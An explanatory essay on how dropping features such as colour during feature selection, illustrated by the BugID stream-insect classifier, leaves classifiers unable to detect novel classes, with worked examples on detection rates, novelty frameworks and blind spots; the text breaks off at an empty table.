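# How sensor and feature choice leaves classifiers blind to new categories

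## The insect classifier and the colour it did not need

A classifier is a computer program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into categories. It works only on features, which are measured or computed quantities such as the length of a leg or the average colour of a wing. The full set of features a system uses to encode an object is its representation, and anything the representation leaves out cannot affect the output. Builders often use feature selection to choose a subset of the available features, usually by how much each one helps to predict the categories they already know. They drop features that do not help because those would still require computing time and training data.

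Dropping a feature can cause trouble when an object belongs to none of those categories, because that feature may have been the only one that distinguished the object from them.

The standard example is BugID, a system for identifying stream insects built by a team of computer scientists, entomologists and engineers at Oregon State University. Thomas Dietterich, a member of the team, described its use of colour on a single slide in *Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at the FLAIRS conference on AI (Dietterich, 2017). He reported that the group had started with monochrome images, which were enough for the insects the system knew, but that colour was very useful for detecting new ones. The story is thinly documented, so the details of the system matter.

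### From the stream to the photograph

Biologists count stream insects to find out how clean the water is. In *Automated Insect Identification through Concatenated Histograms of Local Appearance Features*, Larios, Deng and colleagues write that stonefly larvae are the most informative. They report that most stoneflies score 0, 1 or 2 on a 0-to-10 scale of tolerance to organic pollution, and that a fall in their numbers is often the first sign that a stream is getting worse. Because the larvae live in the stream, they reflect its condition over time, whereas a chemical test measures the water at one moment.

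Collecting a sample takes minutes and little training, but identifying the animals in it can take an expert hours or days. Some monitoring programmes that lack the time or expertise record only that an animal is a stonefly, so they miss what they could have learned about the water from differences between species. BugID was an attempt to make identification possible without that time and expertise.

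Sarpola, Paasch and colleagues (2008) described the hardware in *An Aquatic Insect Imaging System to Automate Insect Classification*. An operator drops a larva into a basin of 70% ethanol, and a pump carries it down a transparent tube. When an infrared sensor detects the larva, the pump stops and a thin side jet holds it under a microscope and spins it. When the jet stops, the larva settles and the camera photographs it, with mirrors providing a second view from 90 degrees away. If neither view shows the larva's back, another pulse of the jet turns it over.

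The camera was a 5-megapixel colour model. The two lower walls of the tube were blue plastic, which made the insect easy to separate from its background. Sarpola and colleagues checked image quality with a test program that used colour to make this separation, then averaged each pixel's three colour channels into one brightness value. The separate software that identified the insects worked in a similar way, and its features did not include colour.

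### From the photograph to a name

Larios and colleagues describe software that identifies insects. Three region detectors first search the image for distinctive patches, such as corners, ridges or the dark markings on a larva's back. The detector the group developed itself starts from a greyscale version of the photograph.

The program then summarises each patch as a list of numbers called a descriptor. BugID used a standard descriptor, SIFT (the scale-invariant feature transform), which Mortensen, Delgado and colleagues explained in *Pattern Recognition for Ecological Science and Environmental Monitoring*. The program takes a square of 16 by 16 pixels around the patch, scaled and rotated to a common frame, and divides it into 16 cells. Within each cell it adds up how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which gives 128 numbers in all. It then rescales these numbers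 to a fixed overall magnitude, so that a dim or low-contrast picture yields the same descriptor as a bright one.

Hue plays no part in computing the descriptors. Mortensen and colleagues add that once the program has computed them, it discards the image and keeps only the unordered "bag" of descriptors, so the system loses colour information at that point.

During training, the software groups similar descriptors into clusters, which act as a dictionary of typical patches. For a new image, it matches every patch to the nearest dictionary entry and counts the matches in a histogram. The version by Larios and colleagues covers four taxa (named groups of organisms, here species or genera) and has a separate dictionary for each taxon and each detector, which gives a histogram with 990 entries. A set of 20 decision trees then classifies the histogram. Each tree votes for one taxon, and the taxon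 with the most votes is the answer.

The program correctly classified 82% of 1,240 images of 263 larvae. Most of its errors confused *Calineuria* with *Doroneuria*, two stoneflies that are hard to tell apart. After practising on 50 labelled images, 26 students and faculty members averaged 78.6% on the pair, while the program scored 79%. Merging the two into one class, which left three classes, raised the program's overall accuracy to 95%.

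Larios and colleagues describe a third taxon, *Yoraperla*, as quite distinctive in both colour and shape, and the program classified 123 of its 124 images correctly from the brightness patterns alone. Colour did carry information about the known insects, but that information was redundant, so someone choosing features would have little reason to include it.

Colour was also worth discarding because a stonefly larva is pale just after it moults and then gradually darkens, so two larvae of the same species can differ in shade more than one would expect. Such differences, which do not matter for the question being asked, are called nuisance variation, and a descriptor that ignores them makes classification easier.

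Mortensen and colleagues did plan to use colour, in a coarse first step that would sort specimens into rough groups by simple properties such as colour histograms before the finer identification began. The step was still under development, and they meant it mainly for mites, springtails and other small soil animals, which have many different body plans. For stoneflies, they saw little need for more than having somebody pick them out by hand at collection, which meant that a person was already removing everything outside the classifier's categories.

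### Every leaf gets an insect's name

Without that person, BugID cannot handle novel classes, which are categories that turn up in use but are absent from the training data. Its trees can vote only for known classes, the categories with labelled examples in the training data. If BugID is shown a twig, all twenty trees still vote for stoneflies, and it labels the twig as a type of stonefly.

This problem is not limited to decision trees. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) describes the later version of the system, which covered 54 groups of stoneflies, mayflies and caddisflies. The researchers used discriminative training, which adjusts a classifier only to tell the known classes apart. This divides the space of possible images into 54 regions with no gaps, so every image falls into one of them. Samples from a real stream also contain leaves, twigs, worms and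 insects of other species, and the program had to label each of these as one of its 54 groups. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) puts the number of freshwater insect species worldwide at about 76,000.

The usual remedy is novelty detection, which means deciding whether an input belongs to none of the known classes. Combining it with classification is called open-set recognition. This is still an active problem for insects, and *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for it. A novelty detector computes a novelty score for each input and rejects the input as novel when the score passes a threshold. The classifier names only the inputs that are not rejected. With BugID, the rejected inputs would go to a taxonomist.

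An obvious candidate for the score is the classifier's own uncertainty. Larios and colleagues tried something similar when they set aside images for which the two leading taxa were nearly tied. Setting aside about 30% of the images raised accuracy above 90% on every task, including the hard pair. But all the images showed stoneflies of known taxa, with no leaves or mayflies, so the test measured only how well uncertainty picks out difficult stoneflies. A leaf can fall deep inside the region of one stonefly taxon, far from any boundary, and the program then misclassifies it with high confidence.

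Setting the threshold always involves a trade between detecting novel insects and avoiding false alarms. To measure it, suppose a detector scores ten insects. The five from known classes score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the five from novel classes score 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The false alarm rate is the share of known-class insects that the detector rejects, and the detection rate is the share of novel-class insects that it rejects.

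| Threshold | Known insects rejected | False alarm rate | Novel insects rejected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 2 of 5 | 40% | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| 6 or more | 1 of 5 | 20% | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 9 or more | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

At the middle threshold, the detector wrongly flags 20% of the known insects as novel and misses 20% of the novel ones. The error rate at the threshold where these two shares match is called the equal error rate, which here is 20%. It summarises the trade-off between the two errors in one number, but the detector can be run at a different threshold.

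A second summary does without a threshold. Pair every novel insect with every known one, which makes 25 pairs, and count the pairs in which the novel insect has the higher score. The count is 21, and 21 divided by 25 is 0.84. This is the AUROC, the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random known one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. (The initials stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves.)

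### The rejection test of 2010

BugID's real figures are close to the toy ones. Lytle, Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues describe the most fully reported test in *Automated processing and identification of benthic invertebrate samples* (2010). They trained the system on nine stonefly taxa, with roughly 100 specimens each of seven taxa and fewer of the other two. To represent unexpected taxa, they photographed ten specimens each of ten others common in stream samples, which they called distractors: six mayflies, two caddisflies, an amphipod (a small crustacean) and another stonefly. They used no distractor images in training.

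Lytle and colleagues built a separate model for rejection, because naming a stonefly depends on the parts in which the taxa differ, while rejecting a mayfly depends on the parts that all the stoneflies share and the mayfly lacks. The rejection model took a histogram of dictionary entries and estimated the probability that the image belonged to any of the nine taxa. Images with too low a probability never reached the classifier. But both the rejection model and the classifier used SIFT descriptors, so neither had access to colour.

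The researchers also had to choose a threshold without using the distractors, because a real user would not have examples of unexpected categories. They treated each of the nine stonefly taxa in turn as novel, fitted the model to the other eight, and found the threshold at which the two error rates were equal. They then averaged the nine thresholds.

With no distractors present, the classifier named 94.5% of the stonefly images correctly. With distractors added, the AUROC was 0.875, 0.875 and 0.859 over three rounds of training and testing on different parts of the data, and the equal error rate was 20.6%, 20.1% and 23.2%. The system rejected 757 of 3,826 stonefly images, about one in five. It rejected 807 of 1,047 distractor tests (349 images, each tested in all three rounds) and classified the other 240 as stoneflies, most often *Zapada*.

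Two of the reported accuracies leave out the stonefly images that the filter rejected. The system correctly named 96.4% of the stonefly images that passed the filter, up from 94.5% without a filter, probably because many of the rejected images were poor. The overall accuracy with distractors included was 89.4%, which matches 2,958 correct names among the 3,309 images the system accepted. Those 2,958 are 77% of all 3,826 stonefly images, and the rest were either misnamed or left for an expert to identify.

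A stricter threshold caught 89.8% of the distractors but also rejected 38.9% of the stoneflies. If an expert has to re-examine those stoneflies, the classifier does not save much time.

The mix of known and novel animals should not change either error rate, because each rate is calculated within its own group. It is therefore unclear why Lytle and colleagues suggested that the trade-off would improve if distractors were rarer than in their test, which had about one distractor image for every 3.5 stonefly images. The mix does affect how far the output can be trusted. If a sample held equal numbers of known and novel animals and the system ran at a 20% equal error rate, one accepted animal in five would be novel and therefore misnamed, even if the classifier made no mistakes among the known animals it accepted. DNA tests would have been another source of evidence, though Lytle and colleagues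 noted that those of the time generally destroyed the specimens and gave only relative counts.

### Figures that do not match

Retellings of the BugID story give different numbers, mostly because there were several collections of photographs. Dietterich mentions 29 classes of insects on the FLAIRS slides and 54 in the magazine article, and both are right. The project's web page, Oregon State University's *Insect Identification for Environmental Monitoring and Ecological Science*, describes the 29 as the first part of a larger database of mayflies, stoneflies and caddisflies, which had 50 taxa when the group wrote the page and later reached 54. By 2011 the group had three collections and had measured the accuracy of its classifiers on each.

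| Collection | Specimens | Images | Best accuracy by 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 stonefly taxa | 773 | 3,826 | 95.1% |
| 29 mixed taxa | 1,596 | 4,722 | 88.1% |
| 54 mixed taxa | 3,394 | 10,173 | 74.3% |

The sources disagree more seriously about accuracy. Dietterich (2021), in *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection*, gives about 90% for the 54-class classifier and repeats the figure in 2024, but the accuracy measured in 2011 was 74.3%. The 90% may be a rounding of the 88.1% measured with 29 classes. It may instead describe the 54-class system after it set aside the 38% of images it was least certain about, when 90% of its remaining identifications were correct. For the 54-class system's accuracy on all images, 74.3% is the figure to use. The 2024 slides also describe 100 specimens from each of the 54 taxa, or 5,400 in total, but the collection held 3,394.

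Accounts of the equal error rate also differ. In the magazine article, Dietterich puts it at more than 20% for the 54 groups and attributes it to a rule that abstained when the classifier had low confidence. On the 2024 slides, he gives 20% for 54 classes and dates the result to 2011. Lytle and colleagues report detailed results that are just as high, but for nine stonefly taxa and a separate probability model. These may be two experiments or one experiment remembered in two ways. Either way, the classifier is not usable without some answer to novel classes, as Dietterich states on the 2024 slides.

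### What Dietterich reported about colour

The colour remark is part of one FLAIRS slide, headed "Anomaly Detection Notes". At first the group used only monochrome images, and feature selection studies showed that these were sufficient. But colour is very useful for detecting novel classes, so his advice is to "use all of your features when looking for anomalies".

Dietterich's slide gives no measurements, including error rates with and without colour. He also does not name the novel classes for which colour helped or the detector that used it. The curve on the previous slide seems to come from a different experiment, described in his magazine article, that used printed letters rather than insects. The known classes were A and B, and the novel classes were the other 24 letters. The article also describes the insect work at length but does not mention colour in that account.

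The BugID papers by Larios, Lytle, Mortensen, Sarpola and their colleagues report no comparison of novelty detection with and without colour. The equal error rates of 20 to 23% from 2010 are for detection without colour, and the papers report no matching run with colour.

So the claim rests on the word of a researcher who helped build the system. That is some evidence, and the papers make the claim believable. The camera recorded colour, the descriptors left it out, brightness alone was enough to name most stoneflies, and the rejection step could have been much better. The size of the benefit is less clear. Colour would easily separate green leaves from brown larvae but might not help separate a brown mayfly from brown stoneflies, so "very useful" could describe a detector that had only learned to reject vegetation.

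Colour could also have helped by picking up differences between photography sessions instead of differences between insects. Larios and colleagues noted that they tended to photograph the specimens of one taxon together, so a quirk of the session, such as the lighting or scratches on the tube, could have revealed the taxon. They judged the lighting to be very consistent and removed by hand the bubbles their detectors had picked up. A novelty detector that uses colour would be more exposed to such quirks than one that uses brightness patterns, particularly if the novel specimens were photographed on a different day. Only a reported experiment could rule out that colour helped in this way.

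Feature selection studies usually test whether colour improves the naming of known insects. The other features may well have been "sufficient" for that task. But a stream sample can also contain new kinds of insect, and such a test does not show whether colour would help to detect them.

BugID also ignores layout, because its bag of descriptors records which patches an image contains but not where they are. Larios and colleagues argued in print that this loss was unimportant, since all stoneflies share one body plan and layout therefore does little to tell them apart. That argument is sound for naming stoneflies, but amphipods and twigs do not share the body plan, which is a reason to expect layout to help with rejecting them. The 2010 rejection model also worked from histograms, so it had no information about layout.

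## What kind of unknown a missing input creates

When BugID's trees split their votes almost evenly between *Calineuria* and *Doroneuria*, the split showed that the program could not separate the two. BugID did not use colour, so its output could not show any uncertainty about a larva's colour.

In the terms of Dietterich's 2017 article, the identity of that larva is a known unknown, something uncertain that the program can reason about explicitly. Its colour is an unknown unknown because the program's model does not represent colour and so cannot express uncertainty about it. Similarly, a medical diagnosis program might report that a patient has one disease with 60% probability and another with 40%. If the patient's real disease is not on the program's list, the program still divides 100% of the probability among the diseases that are.

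What counts as an unknown unknown always depends on the system. The Oregon State team's insect-naming program had no way to represent colour, although everyone on the team knew that insects have colours.

Dietterich gives two reasons why builders have to leave something out of a model. First, nobody can list everything relevant. A car starts only if it has fuel, a working battery and no potato in the tailpipe, among many other conditions, and the consequences of an action are just as hard to list. Second, even with a complete list, a model of everything would need an enormous number of training examples, because a learned model's error rate tends to rise with its complexity and fall with the amount of training data.

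### Four nested spaces

In his 2024 slides, Dietterich draws four regions, one inside the next. The smallest is the task, the problem space a system needs to do its job. The next, the modelled universe, is everything the system's features can represent. The third, the known universe, is everything the designer knows about. The largest, the possible universe, also includes whatever else might exist or happen, and is presumably unbounded.

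A narrow AI system models only as much of the world as its task covers. In deep learning, Dietterich argues, this happens because training on labels produces only the features sufficient to separate the known classes. BugID used features chosen by hand, with much the same result.

Dietterich does not place insect colour in this scheme, but it clearly belongs inside the known universe and outside the modelled one. The designer can therefore add it without discovering anything. A property that nobody has thought of measuring lies out in the possible universe, and the designer cannot find it by choosing more carefully among familiar features.

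A species can be unknown even when the property that would reveal it is known. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that some 90% of Earth's species are completely unknown, so many insect species are unknown, though their colours are mostly familiar. An entomologist who could never list the undescribed species in a stream could still list many of the ways insects differ, such as size, shape, colour and number of gills. If these properties were as unknown as the species, there would be little point in trying to choose inputs for categories that nobody has listed.

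### World, observation and agent

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes an insect that the camera failed to register from one that the classifier ignored, a distinction the nested spaces do not make. The framework covers any agent that receives observations and acts on them, including a classifier whose only action is to report a label.

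The model represents the state of the world as a list of numbers, *w*. A perceptual operator *P* turns it into an observation, *x* = *P*(*w*), which is a list of the same length or shorter. The agent has access only to *x*. A recognition function combines *x* with the agent's current internal state and produces a new internal state and an action. Some internal states may stand for "this is novel", but an agent can lack such states, as BugID did without its rejection step.

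Boult and colleagues then define novelty at each of these levels:

- **World novelty:** the world state differs from every world state in the agent's past experience by more than a threshold.
- **Observation novelty:** the same comparison exceeds its threshold after *P* has turned the world states into observations.
- **Agent novelty:** the recognition function cannot match the observation to any internal state, or matches it to one that stands for novelty.

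The framework names the cases in which the levels differ. Imperceptible novelty is something new in the world that produces no observation novelty, so the agent cannot react to it directly. A new insect that the sensor does not register as new fits this type. In ignored novelty, the world or the observation is novel but the agent treats it as familiar. Faux novelty is a false alarm, in which the observation or the agent's state is novel although the world is not.

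Their worked example is CartPole, a standard test problem in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The program observes the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. If there were also a second cart that the program did not observe and that had no effect on the first, any change in the second cart would be imperceptible. The program does not observe the strength of the push either, but a change in it is perceptible because the first cart then moves differently.

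An omitted variable is imperceptible only if it has no effect on the remaining variables. A new species with an unfamiliar colour may also have slightly longer legs, and a system that doesn't measure colour could still detect the species by its leg length.

Boult and colleagues measure how much a missed novelty matters by regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action. They compute it separately for the world and for the observations. Suppose a new species differs from a known one only in colour. A classifier using grey images mislabels it, so world regret is high. Observation regret is zero if it compares the classifier with the best possible one for the same grey images, because no program could have done better with those inputs.

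In their framework, Boult and colleagues call a novelty with conflicting regrets a "nuisance novelty", which is unrelated to nuisance variation such as lighting. They advise evaluation designers to avoid such cases or at least account for them. Avoiding them would be a mistake in a test of input choice, because these are the cases in which a dropped input does the most harm.

The framework also leaves some freedom about where perception ends and the agent begins. Boult and colleagues count external processing as part of the perceptual operator, so a monochrome camera and a program that turns colour photographs grey are equivalent. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021), which applies the framework to handwritten text, treats the predicted label as the agent's state, which makes agent novelty and perceptual novelty the same. This freedom is fine for defining novelty, but someone repairing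 a system needs to know more exactly where the information was lost.

### Four places where colour can disappear

A monochrome camera's sensor records one brightness value at each point. Suppose two insects have red, green and blue values of 120, 90, 60 and 60, 90, 120. If the camera weights the colours equally, it records 90 for both, and no later processing of the photograph can tell them apart. That would take a new measurement, which is possible only if the object is still there. BugID's larvae are kept in ethanol, so an operator could photograph them again, but a car cannot go back to record a street as it was yesterday.

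**Hand-made features.** BugID lost colour when it converted photographs into descriptors. This loss is reversible if the original photographs still exist, because a programmer can write a new descriptor and run it on them. If a project saves only the descriptors, the loss is as permanent as if the sensor had never recorded colour.

A neural network trained on colour images can still learn internal features that barely respond to colour if colour did not help with the labels. Engineers who have the images can retrain the network for a different purpose, though this takes computing time and perhaps new labels. The features may also retain a weak trace of colour that a separate detector could use.

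Information can be lost at the decision rule, when the representation contains it but the rule doesn't use it. This loss is the easiest to reverse, because engineers can change a threshold or add a rejection step without changing the features.

An easy change doesn't always work, though. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of open-set methods, argues that two long-standing remedies are insufficient: rejecting inputs the classifier is uncertain about, and adding a "garbage" class for irrelevant inputs. According to the survey, the problem with relying on uncertainty is that a system can misname an unknown input with high confidence, as BugID can with a leaf.

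Kumar's 2016 profile for the Future of Life Institute, *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, describes an experiment in which other programs did the same. Dietterich's team tested conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of plausible labels and can abstain by outputting none. It worked very well on known classes. But when the team added novel classes, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) became more confident in its wrong answers as the training data grew. The team saw a similar effect in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then given images from the computer game NetHack. Kumar gives no error rates. A better camera would not have helped, since the network received the game images themselves. The likely causes are its learned features and its decision rule.

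### A twig, a new species, a bleached larva and a broken camera

Suppose two systems identify stoneflies and reject anything unusual, one using greyscale images and the other colour images. Four hypothetical cases show how differently they can behave.

| Case | Novel for the task? | Grey image | Colour image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twig | Yes | Unusual shape | Unusual shape and colour |
| New species that differs only in colour | Yes | Looks familiar | Unusual colour |
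| Known species that preservative has bleached | No | May look familiar | Unusual colour |
| Known species, broken colour camera | No | May look familiar | Unusual colour |

The twig's outline is unlike any stonefly's, so the grey image contains evidence of novelty even without colour. If a system calls the twig a stonefly, its decision rule probably discarded that evidence. BugID is a less clear case because its bag of descriptors also discards layout. If patches of bark happen to resemble patches of larva, the hand-made features cause the error.

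The grey system cannot tell the new species from the known one. The two insects in the sensor example have the same shape and the same grey value of 90 everywhere, so every feature that a program computes from brightness is identical for both, and so is every novelty score. A threshold low enough to reject the new species also rejects the known one. Real species rarely match this exactly in grey, but the closer they come, the less a better detector can help.

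The bleached larva is one reason to leave colour out. It belongs to a known class, so if the task is naming species, an alarm from the colour system is faux novelty. The grey system may still recognise it, since BugID's descriptors cancel an overall change in brightness or contrast. Boult and colleagues make dissimilarity depend on the task, so the same larva could be a real novelty for a laboratory checking how well it stores its specimens. Colour alone also cannot separate a bleached specimen of a known species from a new species that is naturally pale. The system needs other information to do that, such as how long the larva has been in the ethanol.

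The broken camera resembles an example from Boult and colleagues, in which a transmission glitch corrupts the image of an unchanged scene. If the blue channel fails, the values 120, 90, 60 become 120, 90, 0, and the colour system may then reject every larva. The grey average falls from 90 to 70, but if all parts of the larva darken in the same proportion, the descriptors do not change and the fault goes undetected.

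A long run of alarms suggests a broken camera, while an occasional alarm suggests an unusual specimen. Dietterich's article describes change-point detection, which uses this difference by comparing the most recent group of inputs with the group before it. A change in the whole stream is easier to detect than a single novel object, but the method has to wait until enough inputs have arrived.

### Blind spots in two video games

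The BugID papers don't test the effect of leaving out an important variable. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, with agents that learn to play games by trial and error. Their motivating example is a driving simulator without ambulances. A car that learns there may have no feature for an ambulance, so roads with and without one look the same to it. It drives on confidently in both cases, and more practice in the simulator cannot teach it to pull over.

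The paper defines a blind spot as a state in the agent's representation that corresponds to at least one real situation where the agent's chosen action is unacceptable. One bad outcome is therefore enough to prove that a state is a blind spot, but even a hundred good outcomes do not prove that it is safe, because the next situation may look the same to the agent and still make the action unacceptable.

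Each game had a training version and a changed version that stood in for the real world:

- **Catcher:** the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit, and it knows only the horizontal position of the paddle and the position of the fruit. In the changed version, some of the fruit on the right-hand side is bad. The agent should avoid it and loses 100 points for being directly underneath, but it has no feature for the type of fruit.
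- **FlappyBird:** the agent flies a bird between pipes and learns to fly high on the approach. In the changed version, some pipes are copper, and flying high near them costs 100 points. The agent has no feature for the material.

The agent could not learn the best policy in either changed game, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained it to recognize where it needed help. An "oracle", a simulated expert with access to the missing variable, either demonstrated good play or corrected the agent's mistakes. The agent combined this noisy feedback to train a model that predicted which states were blind spots, including states it had never visited. During play, it queried the oracle for the right action whenever the model predicted a blind spot.

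In FlappyBird, with an oracle that objected only to serious mistakes, an agent that never asked for help scored −316.17 and one that always asked scored 12.66. An agent that had learned from corrections asked 14% of the time and scored −125.44. That is a useful improvement, closing about 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, but the score is still very bad.

Demonstrations could make the agent perform worse. One version of the agent watched the oracle play, then asked which of its own choices, where they differed from the oracle's, would have been acceptable. It scored −373.46, below the agent that never asked. The oracle had always flown low near copper pipes, so its demonstrations showed little about the dangerous states the agent would reach by flying high.

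In Catcher, the quality of the blind-spot predictions depended heavily on the source of the feedback. Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured the predictions with the F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of blind spots found, and equals 1 for a perfect predictor. With a strict oracle and feedback on randomly chosen states, the score on unvisited states was 0.99. With demonstrations or corrections, which are more realistic sources, it was between 0.45 and 0.48.

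None of these agents learned that there were two kinds of fruit. In Catcher, the agent could learn that the right-hand side was risky, because bad fruit fell only there and the fruit's position was one of its features. If bad fruit had fallen equally on both sides, position would not have helped the agent predict risk. Ramakrishnan and colleagues state the assumption that blind spots must correlate with something the agent already represents. The same condition appeared in CartPole, where a hidden variable could be detected only through its effect on the observed ones.

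The help also came from outside the agent's representation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that in practice the oracle could be a person or a machine with different sensors. They note that lidar (which measures distance with laser light) records three-dimensional shape but no colour, while a camera does the reverse. The experiment used only two simple games, and the researchers removed a variable on purpose, so it does not measure how often real systems have such gaps. It does show that one missing variable can make an agent perform disastrously, and that feedback from an oracle that has the variable can recover part of the loss.

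### The argument in numbered steps

The case for choosing inputs differently has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Builders, or the training process, choose a classifier's inputs and features by how well they separate the known classes.
2. An input that is useless for separating the known classes can be the one that marks a novel class.
3. Once a system has lost that input, no later processing of what remains can restore it.
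4. Novel classes of this kind occur in use.
5. Therefore, builders should also choose inputs for their ability to reveal novel classes.

The second premise is only about what can happen, so one clear example is enough to establish it. The third is a mathematical claim about a system that has only the remaining data, so returning to a saved photograph or a preserved larva does not contradict it. The estimate that most species are unknown is not enough to support the fourth, because the new species must also differ from the known ones in the input that the builders dropped and differ little in the inputs they kept. If most new species differ in many ways at once, the argument is still valid but matters much less in practice.

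The conclusion also depends on the drawbacks of extra inputs, which can include false alarms, as the bleached larva shows. Dietterich's project abstract, which Kumar reproduces, goes further and states as a key principle that AI systems must consider "as many variables as possible" to detect anomalies and unknown side effects. The four premises do not establish that principle, and Dietterich's own rule about model complexity counts against it. The premises support the weaker claim that failing to separate the known classes is not enough reason to drop an input.

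## Why a feature can be useless for sorting and decisive for novelty

A worked example can show the second premise, that an input useless for separating the known classes can reveal a new one. A short proof establishes the third premise, that later processing cannot restore a lost input. Both the example and the proof start from how builders decide how useful a feature is.

### How builders score a feature

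Suppose a biologist has sorted 100 larvae, 50 each of species A and species B, and noted the shape and colour of each.

| Shape and colour | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, dark | 32 | 8 |
| Narrow, pale | 8 | 2 |
| Broad, dark | 2 | 8 |
| Broad, pale | 8 | 32 |

If the biologist calls every narrow larva A and every broad one B, 80 of the 100 names are right. If the biologist calls every dark larva A and every pale one B, 68 are right, so colour carries some information about the species. But it adds nothing once the biologist knows the shape. Among the narrow larvae, 80% of the dark ones are A (32 of 40), and so are 80% of the pale ones (8 of 10). Among the broad larvae, 20% of each colour are A. In statistical terms, colour is independent of species given shape.

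Mutual information, a common score for features, measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the class. For each feature value *x* and class *y*, it takes the logarithm of *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)), the probability of seeing the two together divided by what it would be if they were unrelated. The score is the average of these logarithms, weighted by *p*(*x*, *y*). If the feature and the class are unrelated, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the score is 0. Telling two equally common species apart takes one bit of information, of which shape provides 0.28 bits and colour 0.10.

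A builder who scores features one at a time might therefore keep colour. A more careful builder calculates the score separately for larvae of each shape and averages the results. This average, called conditional mutual information, is exactly zero for colour, so colour becomes a candidate for removal.

Trial removal leads to the same decision. The builder trains the classifier with and without colour, tests both versions on larvae held back from training, and finds 80% accuracy either way. With a small training sample, the version without colour may even do slightly better, because it is less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample.

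Some training methods select features automatically. They minimise the classifier's errors on the training examples plus a penalty for complexity. Dietterich's FLAIRS slides also include this formula. If the classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, the penalty can be the sum of the weights' absolute values. A weight on colour then adds to the penalty without reducing the errors, except by chance, so training pushes it to zero.

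All three methods give the right result for sorting. The best possible classifier picks the most probable class given the features. If colour is independent of the class given shape, adding colour to shape does not change the probability of any class. The classifier therefore gives each larva the same name with or without colour, and the lowest achievable error does not change.

But every one of these calculations covers only A and B, and none covers a species missing from the sample.

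### A third species arrives

Now suppose shape and colour are measurements that, within each species, are independent of each other and follow normal distributions (bell curves). The training data doesn't include species C.

| Species | Mean shape | Mean colour | Standard deviation of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (known) | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| B (known) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C (novel) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

If A and B are equally common, the best rule for sorting them is to call a larva B when its shape is above 0. This rule misclassifies a larva of B only if its shape is more than two standard deviations below its species' mean, which happens 2.3% of the time, and the error rate for A is the same. Colour cannot lower this error. If *s* is the shape, the log odds in favour of B are ((*s* + 2)² − (*s* − 2)²) / 2 = 4*s*. The colour terms are identical for the two species and cancel, so the ideal weight on colour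 is zero.

Shape cannot help find C either, because B and C have the same distribution of shape. Any rule that uses only shape flags the same share of both, so a rule that flags 5% of B also flags 5% of C.

A rule that flags a larva when its colour is above 1.96 or below −1.96 flags 5% of A and 5% of B, but 97.9% of C, because 1.96 is 2.04 standard deviations below C's mean colour.

If the builders had had labelled specimens of C, feature selection would have immediately identified colour as useful. Sorting B from C by shape is no better than chance, while sorting them by colour, with a cut at 2, has an error rate of 2.3%. Colour separates B from C as well as shape separates A from B.

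This example is enough to support the second premise, but it is extreme, because few new species would match a known one exactly in shape. We next need to ask how much a partial difference in the retained features can help detect a new species.

### A ceiling on the detection rate

Let *p* be the distribution of the retained features among known objects and *q* their distribution among novel ones. Any rejection rule rejects the objects whose feature values fall in some region. The false alarm rate is the probability of that region under *p*, and the detection rate is its probability under *q*.

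The total variation distance between *p* and *q* is the largest difference in probability that any region can produce. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Since no region can produce a larger difference,

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + total variation distance.

A region's difference is the sum of *q* − *p* over its points. Points where *q* is larger than *p* increase the sum and points where it is smaller reduce it, so the region with the largest difference contains exactly the points where *q* is larger. A rule that tosses a coin at some points cannot do better, because it adds only a fraction of *q* − *p* at those points.

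In the example, the colour curves for the known species and for C cross at 2. The region above 2 contains 97.7% of C and 2.3% of the known larvae, so the distance is 95.4%. For shape, the distance between B and C is zero, so the detection rate cannot exceed the false alarm rate.

The third premise follows in one more step. Suppose a program processes the retained features and a rule then accepts or rejects the result. Together, the program and the rule reject some region of the retained features' values. The total variation distance already takes every such region into account, so processing cannot increase it. If the processing has a random element, the combination is one of the coin-tossing rules, which do no better. The same limit applies to a large neural network trained on millions of other images, because once training ends, it only performs a calculation on the features it receives.

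With several known classes, the ceiling on detection should be calculated for each class separately. Suppose half the known larvae are A and half are B, and C resembles B but not A. The distance in shape between the mixture and C is 47.7%, but a shape rule can detect C only by also rejecting B. A rule that rejects 10% of B and almost none of A has an overall false alarm rate of 5% and detects 10% of C. This looks twice as good as guessing, but nearly all the false alarms are B larvae. Detection of C cannot exceed the false alarm rate for B plus the distance between B and C. A shape rule can therefore miss a new species that resembles just one known species.

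The inequality also sets a minimum for the equal error rate. If both errors equal *e*, the detection rate is 1 − *e*, so *e* is at least half of (1 − the distance). BugID's 2010 test had an equal error rate of about 20%, which means that the distance between stoneflies and distractors was at least about 60% in the greyscale features. Those features therefore held a good deal of evidence of novelty. They may have held much more, because a poor detector can perform well below the limit set by the distance, so the test cannot show how much of the remaining error came from the missing colour.

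### Constant features and noisy features

Suppose colour varies much more, with a standard deviation of 4 in all three species. Colour is still useless for sorting A from B. To keep false alarms at 5%, the rule can now flag only colours below −7.84 or above 7.84, so it detects only 17% of C.

The table keeps C's mean colour at 4 and changes only the spread.

| Standard deviation of colour | Total variation distance | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
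|---|---|---|
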